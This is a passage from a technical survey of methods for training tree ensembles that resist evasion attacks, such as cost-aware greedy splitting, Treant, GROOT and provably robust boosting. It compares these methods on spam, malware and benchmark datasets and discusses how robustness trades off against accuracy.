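The procedure works with any score. For XGBoost, the score is the loss that remains after the split, apart from constants:

s = −½ · [ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) ].

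The score rises as the value in the brackets falls, so each uncertain point goes to the side that makes that value smaller. The table shows, step by step, both versions at a threshold of 0.40 in the eight-file example. At the start, only the file at 0.10 is on the left, and the four benign files are on the right.

| File to place | Gini if left | Gini if right | XGBoost bracket if left | XGBoost bracket if right |
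|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0 | **0.267** | 2.67 | **1.20** |
| 0.28 | 0.229 | **0.381** | 1.67 | **0.60** |
| 0.35 | 0.333 | **0.429** | 1.07 | **0.29** |

All three files go to the right in both versions. The gains are 0.5 − 0.429 = 0.071 for Gini and ½ · 0.29 ≈ 0.15 for XGBoost. Both gains are the true worst case.

The greedy algorithm also solves the example on which the four assignments failed. The first malicious file goes to the right because of the tie. The second goes to the left, where the benign files are not yet mixed with malicious ones. The third goes right and the fourth goes left, which leaves two malicious files on each side and a gain of 0.

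It can still fail, because it never changes a placement once made. Suppose one benign file is certain to go left, one malicious file is certain to go right, and the uncertain set contains three malicious files and one benign file, in that order. Using Gini, the algorithm puts all three malicious files on the left, because the only benign file placed so far is there. The uncertain benign file then goes right, and the gain is 0.028. If one of the three malicious files had gone right instead, each side would have one benign and two malicious files, and the gain would be 0.

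When either heuristic misses the worst case, it makes the split look more robust than it is. Every assignment it tries is one the attacker could choose, so the gain it computes is never below the true minimum. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) objects that the four-assignment heuristic gives no upper bound on the loss under attack. The objection also applies to the greedy algorithm, although that algorithm misses the worst case less often.

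### Running time

Chen and colleagues do not state a running time, but it can be worked out from the algorithm's loops. Let m be the number of points at the node, d the number of features and u the size of the largest uncertain set. If the program keeps running totals of the class counts, or of G and H, computing each score takes constant time.

| Method | Scores to compute per threshold | Time per node, after sorting |
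|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | d · m |
| Four assignments (boosted trees) | 4 | d · m |
| Class shares (Gini) | 1, after up to u comparisons of shares | up to d · m² |
| Vos and Verwer's formula (Gini) | A fixed number | d · m |
| Greedy algorithm (any score) | 2u | d · m · u, so up to d · m² |

Sorting adds a term of order d · m · log m for every method. The greedy algorithm avoids the exponential search, but its running time can still grow with the square of the number of training examples. The Twitter spam study trains on 295,870 tweets with 25 features. If every tweet had a different value for each feature and a tenth of the tweets were uncertain at a typical threshold, the root node of one tree would need about 2 × 10¹¹ placements, while the four assignments would need about 30 million scores. In practice, many tweets share a value, especially on count features, and the algorithm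 can skip the repeated thresholds.

For a random forest trained with Gini, the formula is faster and more reliable than the greedy algorithm when only malicious points move. But the greedy algorithm also works for boosted trees, for which no such formula is available. Chen and colleagues implemented the greedy algorithm in XGBoost, and in scikit-learn for random forests.

### How often the greedy algorithm does better

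While training on four benchmark datasets, Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with the 2019 heuristic at every split they evaluated. They counted how often each method found the more damaging assignment, meaning the one with the higher score after the attack.

| Dataset | Splits evaluated | Greedy better | Equal | Greedy worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3,047 | 99.74% | 0.26% | 0% |
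| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 35,597 | 94.13% | 4.66% | 1.21% |
| Engine misfires (ijcnn1) | 424,825 | 90.31% | 1.11% | 8.58% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 796,264 | 87.98% | 6.33% | 5.69% |

The greedy algorithm did better in 88% to 99.7% of cases, which suggests that the worst assignment is usually a partial move not covered by the four assignments. But on the misfire data, it did worse at about 36,000 splits. A program could run both methods and keep the lower gain, since checking the four assignments adds little time. Chen and colleagues did not test this combination.

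The percentages do not show how large the differences were, because a split counts as better even if the greedy algorithm's score is higher by an amount too small to change the choice of split. None of the four datasets comes from security. The comparison also used an L-infinity bound, so it does not show how the algorithms compare when the boxes depend on cost. The models trained with the greedy algorithm were harder to evade on average but lost some accuracy, which a later section examines.

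### What greedy splitting leaves out

Even an exact worst-case gain at every node would not guarantee a robust ensemble. One reason is that training can miss the best threshold. Ordinary training needs to try only one threshold between two neighbouring points, because the gain is the same anywhere between them. But the worst-case gain can change within that interval, at any value where the attacker becomes able or unable to move a point across the threshold.

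Suppose the attacker in the eight-file example could raise the feature by 0.25 instead of 0.20. The malicious file at 0.35 could then reach 0.60 and cross the threshold at 0.575, reducing that threshold's worst-case gain to 0.125. A threshold at 0.65 would keep the gain of 0.3 because the file could not reach it, but an algorithm that tries only midpoints would not test it. It would choose 0.75, which has a gain of 0.167 and puts two benign files on the malicious side instead of one. Vos and Verwer's algorithm, GROOT, avoids this by also trying the two ends of each point's range, for at most three candidates per point.

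The uncertain set at a node contains only training points that reached that node. In the 2019 version of XGBoost, the attacker affects only the scores, so each point still goes to the child where its original values put it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm likewise returns only a feature and a threshold, not the attacker's assignment of points. Nodes further down can therefore miss points that a real attacker would send there.

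Suppose a tree splits the eight files at 0.40. The right child receives four benign files and no malicious ones, so it becomes a leaf labeled benign. An attacker can get three of the four malicious files into that leaf. If the algorithm had passed those three to the right child, it could have looked for another split there, perhaps on a feature that is hard for the attacker to change. GROOT does this by moving as many points as the worst case requires, chosen at random from the uncertain set.

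Passing a point down to later nodes assumes that the attacker will still want to move it once the tree is finished. Calzavara and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using seven points with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can change feature p by up to 1 but cannot change feature q. The first split is on p, and only the point with target 0 can cross it.

Against this attacker, the best leaf values are −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right. The attacker pushes the movable point to the right, and the total squared error is 3.7. The algorithm then splits the right leaf on q into leaves with values 1 and 2. The movable point lands in the leaf with value 1, where its error is 1, so the total appears to fall to 2.5. But the attacker can now cause more error by leaving the point in the left leaf, where its error is 2.25. The true total is 3.75, so the split slightly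 increases the error under attack.

Treant prevents this by restricting the values of the new leaves. In the example, it raises one leaf's value from 1 to 1.5, which makes the movable point's error 2.25 on either side and reduces the total to 3.0. The 2019 and 2021 algorithms have no such restriction.

When a boosted model grows a new tree, it calculates each point's derivatives from the earlier trees' predictions on the unaltered input. Suppose those trees correctly give a file a 95% probability of being malicious. With the logistic loss, its g is −0.05, compared with −0.5 before the first tree, so the file has little influence on the new splits. But a low-cost change to the file might flip several of the earlier trees at once, and the new tree would then have to help correct the prediction.

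Treating trees separately can also make the attacker too strong, because it lets him raise a file's entropy for one tree and lower it for another. These errors work in opposite directions, and a node's worst-case gain does not show which is larger, so an evaluator still has to attack the finished ensemble as a whole.

Some evidence suggests that greedy training loses little compared with optimal training, at least for shallow trees. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, train all the nodes of a single tree together. They count a training point as an error if the attacker can move it to any leaf with the wrong label. For a single tree, this count is exactly the number of errors under the worst-case attack, so a solver only has to minimise it, with no separate maximisation for the attacker. On six datasets, the solver found depth-2 trees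 and proved them optimal on the training data. The greedy methods GROOT and Treant came close to the optimal scores.

For small trees, choosing one split at a time seems to lose little. The result is less informative about the spam detectors of Chen and colleagues, which have 150 trees with a depth of up to 24. The tests also used an L-infinity bound and greedy methods that pass diverted points down the tree.

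## What other ways are there to harden a tree ensemble?

Cost-aware splitting accounts for the attacker's costs when choosing each threshold. A defender can also keep the split rule and add evasive samples to the training data, or change the training objective. The methods differ in which attacker costs they can handle and in the formal guarantees, if any, they provide for the trained model.

### Training on successful evasions

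The oldest method is adversarial boosting, from Kantchelian and colleagues. Before growing each new tree, the algorithm attacks the current ensemble, adds the evasive inputs to the training set with their correct labels, and fits the new tree to the larger set. Rajhans and Khawarev used a simpler version, retraining on samples from one round of Square attacks against a finished model.

Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million evasive inputs this way on a handwritten digit task. They report that the hardened model lost no accuracy and was the hardest to evade in their benchmark, which also included neural networks and linear models.

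They did not generate those inputs with their exact MILP, which took 27.5 seconds per input on the web spam model. At that rate, 11 million attacks would take almost ten years on one machine. The attacks also can't all be generated in advance, because each new tree changes the ensemble and can make the old evasions useless.

Kantchelian and colleagues therefore used an approximate attack that changes one feature at a time and quickly calculates how each change affects the ensemble's output. This attack minimises the number of changed features (L0 distance). According to Vos and Verwer, the hardened model resisted L0 attacks better but did worse under other distances.

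Hardening a model against L0 attacks can weaken it against L1 and L2 attacks. Suppose a detector relies on one feature, and a malicious sample lies 0.3 above the threshold. The attacker has to change that feature by 0.3. If a hardened detector instead takes a majority vote over nine features, and the sample lies only 0.01 above each threshold, the attacker has to change five features. But the L1 distance falls from 0.3 to 0.05, and the L2 distance from 0.3 to about 0.022.

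Adversarial boosting can use any attacker costs that the attack used in training can handle, including costs that depend on direction. But it doesn't guarantee robustness. Calzavara and colleagues point out that it minimises the average error over the original inputs and a sample of evasions. An attacker at test time may find an evasion unlike any in the sample, and the worst-case error can be high even when the average error is low.

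### Treant: attack rules and a budget

Calzavara and colleagues' own algorithm, Treant, describes the attacker by a budget K and a set of rules. Each rule has the form

if a ≤ x_j ≤ b, add any amount between δ_l and δ_u to x_j, at a cost of k.

The attacker can apply the rules in any order and as often as he likes until the budget runs out.

In one of their examples, a feature has the value 9 and the attacker needs to raise it above 12. His only rule applies to values from 6 to 10, raises the value by at most 3 and costs 1 per use, and his budget is 2. If he adds 3 first, he reaches 12, where the rule no longer applies. He has to add 1 and then 3, which takes him to 13 and uses up his budget.

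The rules can set different costs for raising and lowering a feature. For example, if a rule allows changes from −0.05 to +0.20 at a cost of 1, lowering the feature costs four times as much per unit as raising it. The cost can also vary along the feature's range, using different rules for different starting values. A rule that allows any change to any feature at a cost of 1 gives an L0 limit, and many small steps approximate an L1 limit. The published version cannot exactly express an L-infinity bound, because the attacker can use the whole budget on a single feature.

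### Choosing leaf values against the worst case

The Gini-based methods first decide where the attacker puts the uncertain points and then score the split. Treant instead looks for the two leaf values that give the lowest loss under attack. With L, R and ΔI as in the previous section, it minimises

Σ_{i∈L} ℓ(v_L, y_i) + Σ_{i∈R} ℓ(v_R, y_i) + Σ_{i∈ΔI} max( ℓ(v_L, y_i), ℓ(v_R, y_i) ),

where v_L and v_R are the leaf values, y_i is the true label or target of point i, and ℓ is the loss on one point.

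The third sum replaces the search over 2^|ΔI| assignments. Once the leaf values are fixed, the attacker sends each uncertain point to the leaf where its loss is larger, regardless of where the other points go. If ℓ is convex, the whole expression is too, and a numerical solver can find the best pair of values.

In the seven-point example from the previous section, ordinary training gives the leaves the values −1 and 2. With these values, the squared error is 2 without an attack and 5 under attack, compared with 3.7 under attack for Treant's values.

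### Carrying attacks down the tree

Treant sends each uncertain point to the leaf where its loss is larger. To keep later splits from changing the attacker's best choice, it records the smaller of the point's two losses, γ, and imposes two constraints:

- On the side that received the point, later splits must keep its loss at γ or above.
- On the other side, later splits must keep its loss at γ or below.

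In the seven-point example, γ is 2.25 for the movable point, and the first constraint raises the later leaf's value from 1 to 1.5. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance.

The algorithm also records how much of the budget the attacker has spent to push each point to its current node. An attacker who used most of the budget at the root may be unable to push the point across a threshold further down. The calculation requires that no path test the same attackable feature twice, so Treant forbids paths that do.

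Each accepted split therefore lowers the tree's worst-case loss on the training data, up to the solver's numerical error. The guarantee applies to a single tree. In a forest, each tree is trained against an attacker with a full budget, although a real attacker has to evade most of the trees with one budget. Training thus assumes too strong an attacker, which is safe but may reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

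In the worst case, the time needed to decide whether a point is uncertain grows exponentially with the ratio of the budget to the lowest rule cost, but it is constant if each feature has only one rule.

### How Treant performed

Calzavara and colleagues compared a forest of Treant trees with adversarial boosting and with boosted trees that use the 2019 four-assignment heuristic. They wrote attack rules for four datasets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve when the attacker has the largest budget and training assumed that same budget. This area is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

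| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Four-assignment heuristic | Treant forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Credit card default | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Malware | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Treant's lead is large on the census data, where the heuristic does little better than guessing, but the two methods tie on malware. The malware features record which of 1,000 functions a program imports, and the attacker could add only three of them. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that the heuristic works well there because the features are binary. A real malware author could add many more functions, so the test provides little evidence of how either method would perform against one.

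Part of Treant's robustness comes from making little use of features that an attacker can change. On the wine data, its forest hardly used residual sugar or volatile acidity, two such features, while both competing models relied on them. It still used the alcohol level, which the attacker could also change, because it was so informative.

Treant also tolerated a wrong guess about the attacker's budget, which matters to a security team that can only estimate it. Forests trained for a much smaller budget than the attacker's did almost as well as those trained for the right one. The competing methods gave erratic results in the same test.

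### GROOT: a formula and a box

Vos and Verwer's algorithm GROOT accepts less detailed costs than Treant and trains much faster. The user gives each feature two limits, one for lowering it and one for raising it. The pair (0, 0) fixes a feature, and (0, ∞) lets it rise freely but never fall. These limits form a box constraint, so GROOT can represent costs that depend on direction, but it can't represent a total budget across features. The user also chooses whether benign points can move.

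The previous section gave GROOT's formula for the case where only malicious points move, which finds the worst split exactly. If both classes move, the Gini impurity is highest wherever the same share of each class lies on the left:

(L₀ + y) / N₀ = (L₁ + x) / N₁,

where x and y are the numbers of uncertain malicious and benign points on the left. Many pairs can satisfy this equation. GROOT takes the one nearest the original arrangement, rounds it to whole numbers and cuts it off at what the attacker can move. Because of the rounding and cutting, it can miss the worst case when both classes move.

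GROOT also has a setting, ρ, for the share of movable points that attackers will move. A company might expect only some malware authors to adapt to its detector. In the eight-file example from the previous section, three malicious files could cross the threshold at 0.40, which reduced that threshold's gain to 0.071. With ρ = 1/3, only one of them crosses and the gain is 0.3, the same as at the safer threshold of 0.575. With a smaller ρ, training would choose 0.40. Setting ρ below 1 can preserve accuracy, but the split score is then no longer a worst case.

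Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.1. On average, GROOT and Treant had about 21% higher accuracy under attack than ordinary trees and about 2% higher than trees trained with the four-assignment heuristic. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, accuracy under attack was 34.0% for an ordinary tree, 83.7% for Treant, 84.3% for the heuristic and 87.4% for GROOT. Treant did better on some other datasets. The test may have put Treant at a disadvantage because Vos and Verwer had to modify its rules to imitate an L-infinity bound.

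GROOT was about 100 times as fast as Treant on average. Its running time grows as n log n with the number of training points n, as in ordinary tree training. Vos and Verwer extended the method to random forests in the version published in 2021. Training with GROOT does not prove that the finished forest is robust, so a defender still has to verify it.

### Boosting with a bound on the ensemble's loss

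Treant and GROOT train each tree of a forest separately. In boosting, a new tree should correct the errors that remain when an attacker targets all the earlier trees. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) builds this goal into the loss.

They start with stumps, which are trees with a single split. Under an L-infinity bound, sorting the thresholds of T stumps and checking the intervals between them gives the exact lowest score in O(T log T) time. This also gives the exact worst-case loss, because the loss rises as the score of the correct class falls. Each boosting step then adds the stump that minimises the sum of these losses over the training set.

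For deeper trees, an exact calculation is NP-hard, so they use the sum of each tree's lowest reachable output. For a training input x with label y = +1 or −1, the worst-case loss is at most

L( Σ_t min_δ y · f_t(x + δ) + min_δ y · f_new(x + δ) ),

where δ ranges over the allowed changes, f_t are the earlier trees, and f_new is the tree being grown. The algorithm chooses splits that minimise the total of these bounds. A training point that the attacker can push to either side of a split counts at both children.

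The difference from ordinary boosting can be large. Suppose the earlier trees give a malicious file a score of +3, but their lowest reachable outputs add up to −1. With the exponential loss that Andriushchenko and Hein use, the file's weight in fitting the next tree is e^(−3) ≈ 0.05 in ordinary boosting and e^1 ≈ 2.7 when training uses the bound. The bound therefore makes the file count about 55 times as much, so protecting it matters much more in fitting the next tree.

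This sum is the quick lower bound from the section on verification, so a positive value after training proves that the ensemble is robust on that input. The bound can combine leaves that no single input reaches together, so training may guard against impossible attacks.

Andriushchenko and Hein train against a uniform L-infinity bound. The stump calculation needs only a separate range for each feature, and the tree bound needs only a list of reachable leaves. Both would so work with a box constraint, though the published method does not include one. A limit on total cost would break the exact calculation for stumps.

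The main results are for images. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, at most 12.5% of test images were misclassified or open to evasion when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was competitive with neural networks with similar proofs of robustness.

Training time grows with the square of the number of examples, n, which is a problem for large malware collections. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (2022) presents methods that are also provably robust but whose training time grows only as n log n.

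### Optimal robust trees

Greedy methods can fail when no single split helps but two splits together separate the classes. Vos and Verwer's ROCT avoids this by training all the nodes of a robust tree at once. They write the task as either a MILP or a maximum satisfiability problem, in which a solver tries to meet as many logical conditions as possible. If the solver finishes, no tree of the same size makes fewer errors under attack on the training data than the one it returns.

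The same work gives an upper limit on the accuracy that any classifier can reach under attack. The calculation pairs benign and malicious points that the attacker can make identical, using each point at most once. No classifier can get both points in a pair right, so it must make at least as many errors as there are pairs. A standard bipartite matching algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs, which gives the limit.

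In the eight-file example, an attacker can raise a malicious file's feature value by up to 0.20. The malicious files at 0.28 and 0.35 can both reach the benign file at 0.45, and no malicious file can reach any other benign file. Each file can belong to only one pair, so the largest number of pairs is one. A classifier that uses only this feature can therefore get at most seven of the eight files right under attack, and the split at 0.575 achieves this.

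A defender could run this calculation before training. A low limit would mean that no detector can perform well with the chosen features and attacker ranges, so the defender would need features that are harder to change. ROCT itself is practical only for very small trees because its running time grows exponentially.

### A comparison from 2025

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets, using at most 10,000 examples from each. One dataset, Microsoft's malware prediction data, comes from a Kaggle contest that involved predicting which Windows machines will be infected rather than detecting malicious files. No model in the study was more than 60% accurate on it.

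Earlier studies mostly picked the size of the attack by hand. Gerlach and colleagues set it automatically for each dataset, in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary random forest.
2. Use a MILP to find the share of correctly classified test inputs that an attacker can flip with changes of size ε.
3. Adjust ε and repeat until the share is about 10%.
4. Use that ε to test all the methods.

The resulting values of ε ranged from 0.06 on German credit data to 0.00015 on payment fraud data. The procedure makes datasets easier to compare, but it bases ε on a model's weakness rather than an attacker's costs. A fragile forest leads to a tiny ε even if real attackers can make large changes. The value also depends on the particular forest. In the later tests on fraud data, the ordinary random forest fell from 77% to 10% accuracy under an attack meant to flip about a tenth of its correct predictions.

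The table gives median robust accuracy and training time on three of the datasets. Ionosphere is a small set of 351 radar measurements.

| Model | Malware | Time (s) | Fraud | Time (s) | Ionosphere | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.45 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| GROOT forest | 0.58 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
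| Forest with 2019 heuristic | 0.57 | 4.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| Boosted trees with 2019 heuristic | 0.46 | 14.1 | 0.41 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Provably robust stumps | 0.60 | 442 | 0.78 | 2,823 | 0.90 | 36 |
| Treant forest | Ran out of time | – | Ran out of time | – | 0.88 | 2,905 |

GROOT forests and random forests with the 2019 heuristic gave the most robustness for their training time. Provably robust stumps did slightly better on the malware and fraud data but took over 100 times as long to train. Treant exceeded the 48-hour limit for training, tuning and verification on the larger datasets.

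The 2019 heuristic helped forests much more than boosted trees, and Gerlach and colleagues say they are unsure why. This may be because the boosted version calculates each point's influence from predictions on unaltered inputs, the weakness that Andriushchenko and Hein's bound avoids. The study did not test this.

Adding random noise to the training data was not a reliable substitute for any of these methods. On the German credit data, it raised a forest's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78 but cut its robust accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50.

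The robust accuracies may make some models look better than they are because, as Gerlach and colleagues note, a model can become robust by mostly predicting the larger class. On the fraud data, the provably robust stumps had an accuracy of 0.78 both with and without an attack. The study does not report false positive rates, which would show what kind of errors the stumps made.

### Verification as the bottleneck

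Gerlach and colleagues verified every model with the MILP. GROOT forests and forests with the 2019 heuristic took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Provably robust stumps were about ten times faster to verify than to train. Treant forests were up to 1,000 times faster to verify than to train, but this usually didn't make up for their slow training.

Verification time matters during training too, because a team that tunes for robustness has to verify a model for every combination of settings it tries. For a GROOT forest, the solver would take up most of the tuning time. Gerlach and colleagues checked only a small part of the validation data during tuning to save time. They also tried a faster heuristic check, but its results were inconsistent.

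Verification time grew steeply with tree depth and the number of trees. Boosted ensembles were roughly ten times faster to verify than most forests, but the tuned models differed in size, so the difference could come from the training method, the size, or both. When used to choose ε, a forest with a tenth of the trees gave similar values on the larger datasets and cut solver time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

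The table compares the methods with the greedy algorithm of the previous section.

| Method | Attacker costs it accepts | Guarantee | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy cost-aware splitting | Box, with separate limits by direction | None | 150 trees on 295,870 tweets |
| Adversarial boosting | Any that the attack can handle; published for L0 | None | 11 million evasive inputs with a fast attack |
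| Treant | Rules with costs, directions and a total budget | Each split lowers one tree's worst-case training loss | Over 48 hours on datasets of 10,000 examples |
| GROOT | Box, with separate limits by direction | Exact worst-case Gini at each split if only malicious points move | Seconds on 10,000 examples |
| Provably robust boosting | Uniform L-infinity bound; a box should also work | Exact worst-case loss for stumps, upper bound for deeper trees | Up to 47 minutes for stumps on 10,000 examples |
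| Optimal robust trees | Box | Fewest training errors under attack for one tree of a given size | Proven optimal at depth 2 |

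## How much accuracy does cost-aware robustness cost?

Robust training usually makes a detector less accurate on unaltered inputs. The loss depends on how far apart the classes are relative to how far an attacker can move an input within their budget. In the most detailed measurements on security data, which cover Twitter spam, one of the better compromises made evasion about ten times as expensive but tripled the false positive rate (FPR).

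### Why robust splits lose accuracy

In the eight-file example from the section on choosing splits, cost-aware training moved the threshold from 0.40 to 0.575. The new threshold made one error on unaltered files but reduced the errors under attack from three to one.

Training also trades accuracy for robustness when it chooses features. If the most informative feature is easy to change, its worst-case gain is low, so the algorithm splits on a less informative feature that is harder to change. The loss of accuracy can be large. Kireev and colleagues' fraud detectors lost seven percentage points without the features that attackers could change.

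*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that robustness and accuracy are inherently in tension, because an ordinary model uses every feature that correlates with the label, while a robust model cannot rely on the weakly correlated ones. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a numerical example in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 90% of the time, and each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

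The example uses a linear classifier, but a majority vote among one-split trees behaves the same way. With d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of 0.1y, so a tree that splits on one of them at 0 is right only 54% of the time. A vote of 10,000 such trees, one per feature, is almost always right. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can change the means from 0.1y to −0.1y, which makes the vote almost always wrong. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a move of 0.2 cannot change its sign. A tree that uses only this feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack, which is about ten points below the vote's accuracy without an attack.

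The result depends on how far the attacker can move the weak features. If he can move them by only 0.05, the vote is still right more than 99.99% of the time, and a defender who drops those features loses ten points of accuracy unnecessarily.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary detectors depend on features that take little work to change. Its dataset describes 11,055 websites with 30 features, each of which is −1 (typical of phishing), 0 or +1 (typical of legitimate sites). The attacker can only move features towards +1. Changing a surface feature, such as the site's certificate or the links on its pages, costs 1 or 2 units, where one unit is roughly a day's work. Changing a feature such as the age of the domain costs 4 or 8.

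An exact search on 300 phishing sites found a median evasion cost of 2 for all four models, from a logistic regression with 92.7% accuracy to an XGBoost model with 96.5%. Three surface features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes in the cheapest evasions. The median stayed at 2 when Allagan and colleagues cut the features to eight, most of them hard to change. This was because one of the eight was the certificate, which an operator can replace for free. A defender can therefore give up a lot of information and gain little robustness if one cheap, influential feature remains.

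Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the costs of the features rather than on the type of model. They prove that if at least half of the detected sites can evade a model with a single lowest-cost change, the median evasion cost cannot exceed the cost of that change. This follows from the definition of a median, and the share of such sites depends on the model. All four models had ordinary training, so the experiment does not show whether robust training could have raised the median.

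### When the trade-off disappears

Accuracy and robustness conflict only where attackers can make inputs from different classes look alike. In the terms of *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), this is where the regions reachable from those inputs overlap. With an L-infinity bound of r on both classes, these regions don't overlap if points from different classes are more than 2r apart.

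With a box constraint, the condition is easier to meet. Suppose attackers alter only malicious samples. A malicious sample x can imitate a benign sample z only if

−l_j ≤ z_j − x_j ≤ h_j for every feature j,

where l_j and h_j are the box's limits for that feature. One feature on which the gap exceeds the limit is enough to keep the two apart, and it can be a different feature for each pair. For example, suppose a spammer can lower the length of his redirect chain's route by at most 0.03 of its scale. If his value is 0.5 and a benign tweet's is 0.1, he cannot imitate that tweet even if he can change the other 24 features freely.

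*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that several image datasets are separated in this sense, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. It attributes the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) proved that if d features are scaled to run from −1 to 1 and the classes are at least 2r apart, some tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies all the training data correctly. The tree they construct is also robust at the training points.

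Such a tree can be far too large to use. Moshkovitz and colleagues give an example in which each of the d features is −1 or +1 and the label depends on whether the number of +1s is odd or even. The classes are as far apart as they can be, but a tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ needs at least γ · 2^d nodes. With 25 features, as in the Twitter study, 90% accuracy would take more than 13 million nodes. Separation guarantees that a robust and accurate tree exists, but a training algorithm may not be able to find or store it.

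Real data come close to separation. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove less than 12% of the points from most of the datasets they tested to reach r = 0.05. Vos and Verwer used matching to calculate the highest accuracy any classifier can reach under attack, and found large differences between datasets. An L-infinity bound of 0.1 did not lower this limit on data about printing faults (cylinder-bands), but on data about blood donors it lowered the limit so far that no model could do better than always predicting the more common class.

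### Boosted trees on four benchmarks

Chen and colleagues first tested their greedy algorithm with an L-infinity bound and no feature costs. They compared boosted trees trained with the ordinary method, the 2019 four-assignment heuristic, and the greedy algorithm, and used the MILP to find each model's minimal evasion distance. Each table cell lists results for the three models in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | FPR (%) | Average evasion distance |
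|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.8 / 96.4 / 99.3 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.219 / 0.329 / 0.441 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5 / 88.1 / 89.6 | 2.57 / 4.44 / 7.38 | 0.034 / 0.056 / 0.066 |
| Engine misfires | 97.9 / 96.0 / 93.7 | 1.64 / 2.15 / 1.62 | 0.027 / 0.033 / 0.046 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.3 / 99.3 / 98.6 | 0.58 / 0.68 / 1.65 | 0.061 / 0.313 / 0.332 |

On average, the greedy algorithm's models had 2.78 times the evasion distance of ordinary models and 1.25 times that of the 2019 models. Much of the first gain comes from the digits dataset, where the ratio was 5.45, while the other three datasets averaged 1.89.

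The loss of accuracy ranged from zero to almost seven points. The greedy model was the most accurate on the breast cancer data, but its lead over the ordinary model was only two of the 137 test samples. On the RNA data, it lost 6.8 points of accuracy and its FPR almost tripled, but its evasion distance about doubled.

The comparison with the 2019 method is not quite even. Chen and colleagues searched for the bound ε that gave their own models the best accuracy, but took the 2019 models' bounds from the earlier work. On the RNA data, their own bound was 0.035 and the 2019 bound was 0.20, which can be much too large for that dataset. When they trained random forests on it with the 2019 heuristic, reducing ε from 0.20 to 0.03 raised the best validation accuracy from 79.5% to 91%. They also measured evasion distances on only 100 inputs for every dataset except RNA, where they used 5,000.

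Newer results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be very small when the attacker is tightly limited. In the 2025 comparison by Gerlach and colleagues, GROOT forests matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary random forests on five of six datasets and lost three points on the German credit dataset. The researchers tuned every model for both accuracy and robust accuracy. On three of the datasets, this tuning alone made ordinary models about as robust as specially trained ones.

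### A forest that looks robust because it misses most positives

Chen and colleagues also trained random forests on the four benchmarks. These forests' evasion distances were on average 3.52 times those of ordinary forests. In their text, they give an average ratio of 1.7 to the 2019 method's distances, but the four ratios in their results (1.11, 1.32, 2.07 and 1.40) average 1.48.

The largest of those ratios comes from the misfire data. The greedy algorithm's forest had an average evasion distance of 0.111, compared with 0.028 for the ordinary forest. The greedy forest's accuracy was 92.3% and its FPR was 0.08%, but these figures are weak evidence of a good detector. Because 90.5% of the test inputs belong to the negative class, a model that always predicts "negative" would be 90.5% accurate with an FPR of 0.

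The published figures imply that this forest recognised only about 19% of the positive inputs, compared with about 92% for the ordinary forest. This forest's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.749, where random guessing gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model rarely predicts the positive class and take this as a reason to look beyond L-infinity bounds.

A model that almost always predicts the same class has a large average evasion distance because most inputs belong to that class and lie far from any region with the other label. This robustness is worthless in a security detector if the common class is benign, because the attacker wants that prediction and usually gets it without changing anything. Evaluators should therefore measure a detector's evasion costs on malicious inputs and count those it misses unaltered as evasions with a cost of zero.

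### Nineteen cost settings for Twitter spam

The Twitter study is the main test of training with feature costs. Chen and colleagues compared 19 boosted models (M1 to M19) from the four families described earlier with an ordinary model and three models (C1 to C3) that used the 2019 method and an L-infinity bound.

The table lists ten of the 23 models. Each of the last four columns shows the average minimum cost of evasion with one family's weights.

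| Model | Limits: negligible, low, medium, high cost | Accuracy (%) | FPR (%) | Cost1 | Cost2 | Cost3 | Cost4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.38 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| C1 | 0.03 for all | 96.59 | 5.49 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| C2 | 0.05 for all | 94.51 | 7.27 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| C3 | 0.10 for all | 91.89 | 11.96 | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
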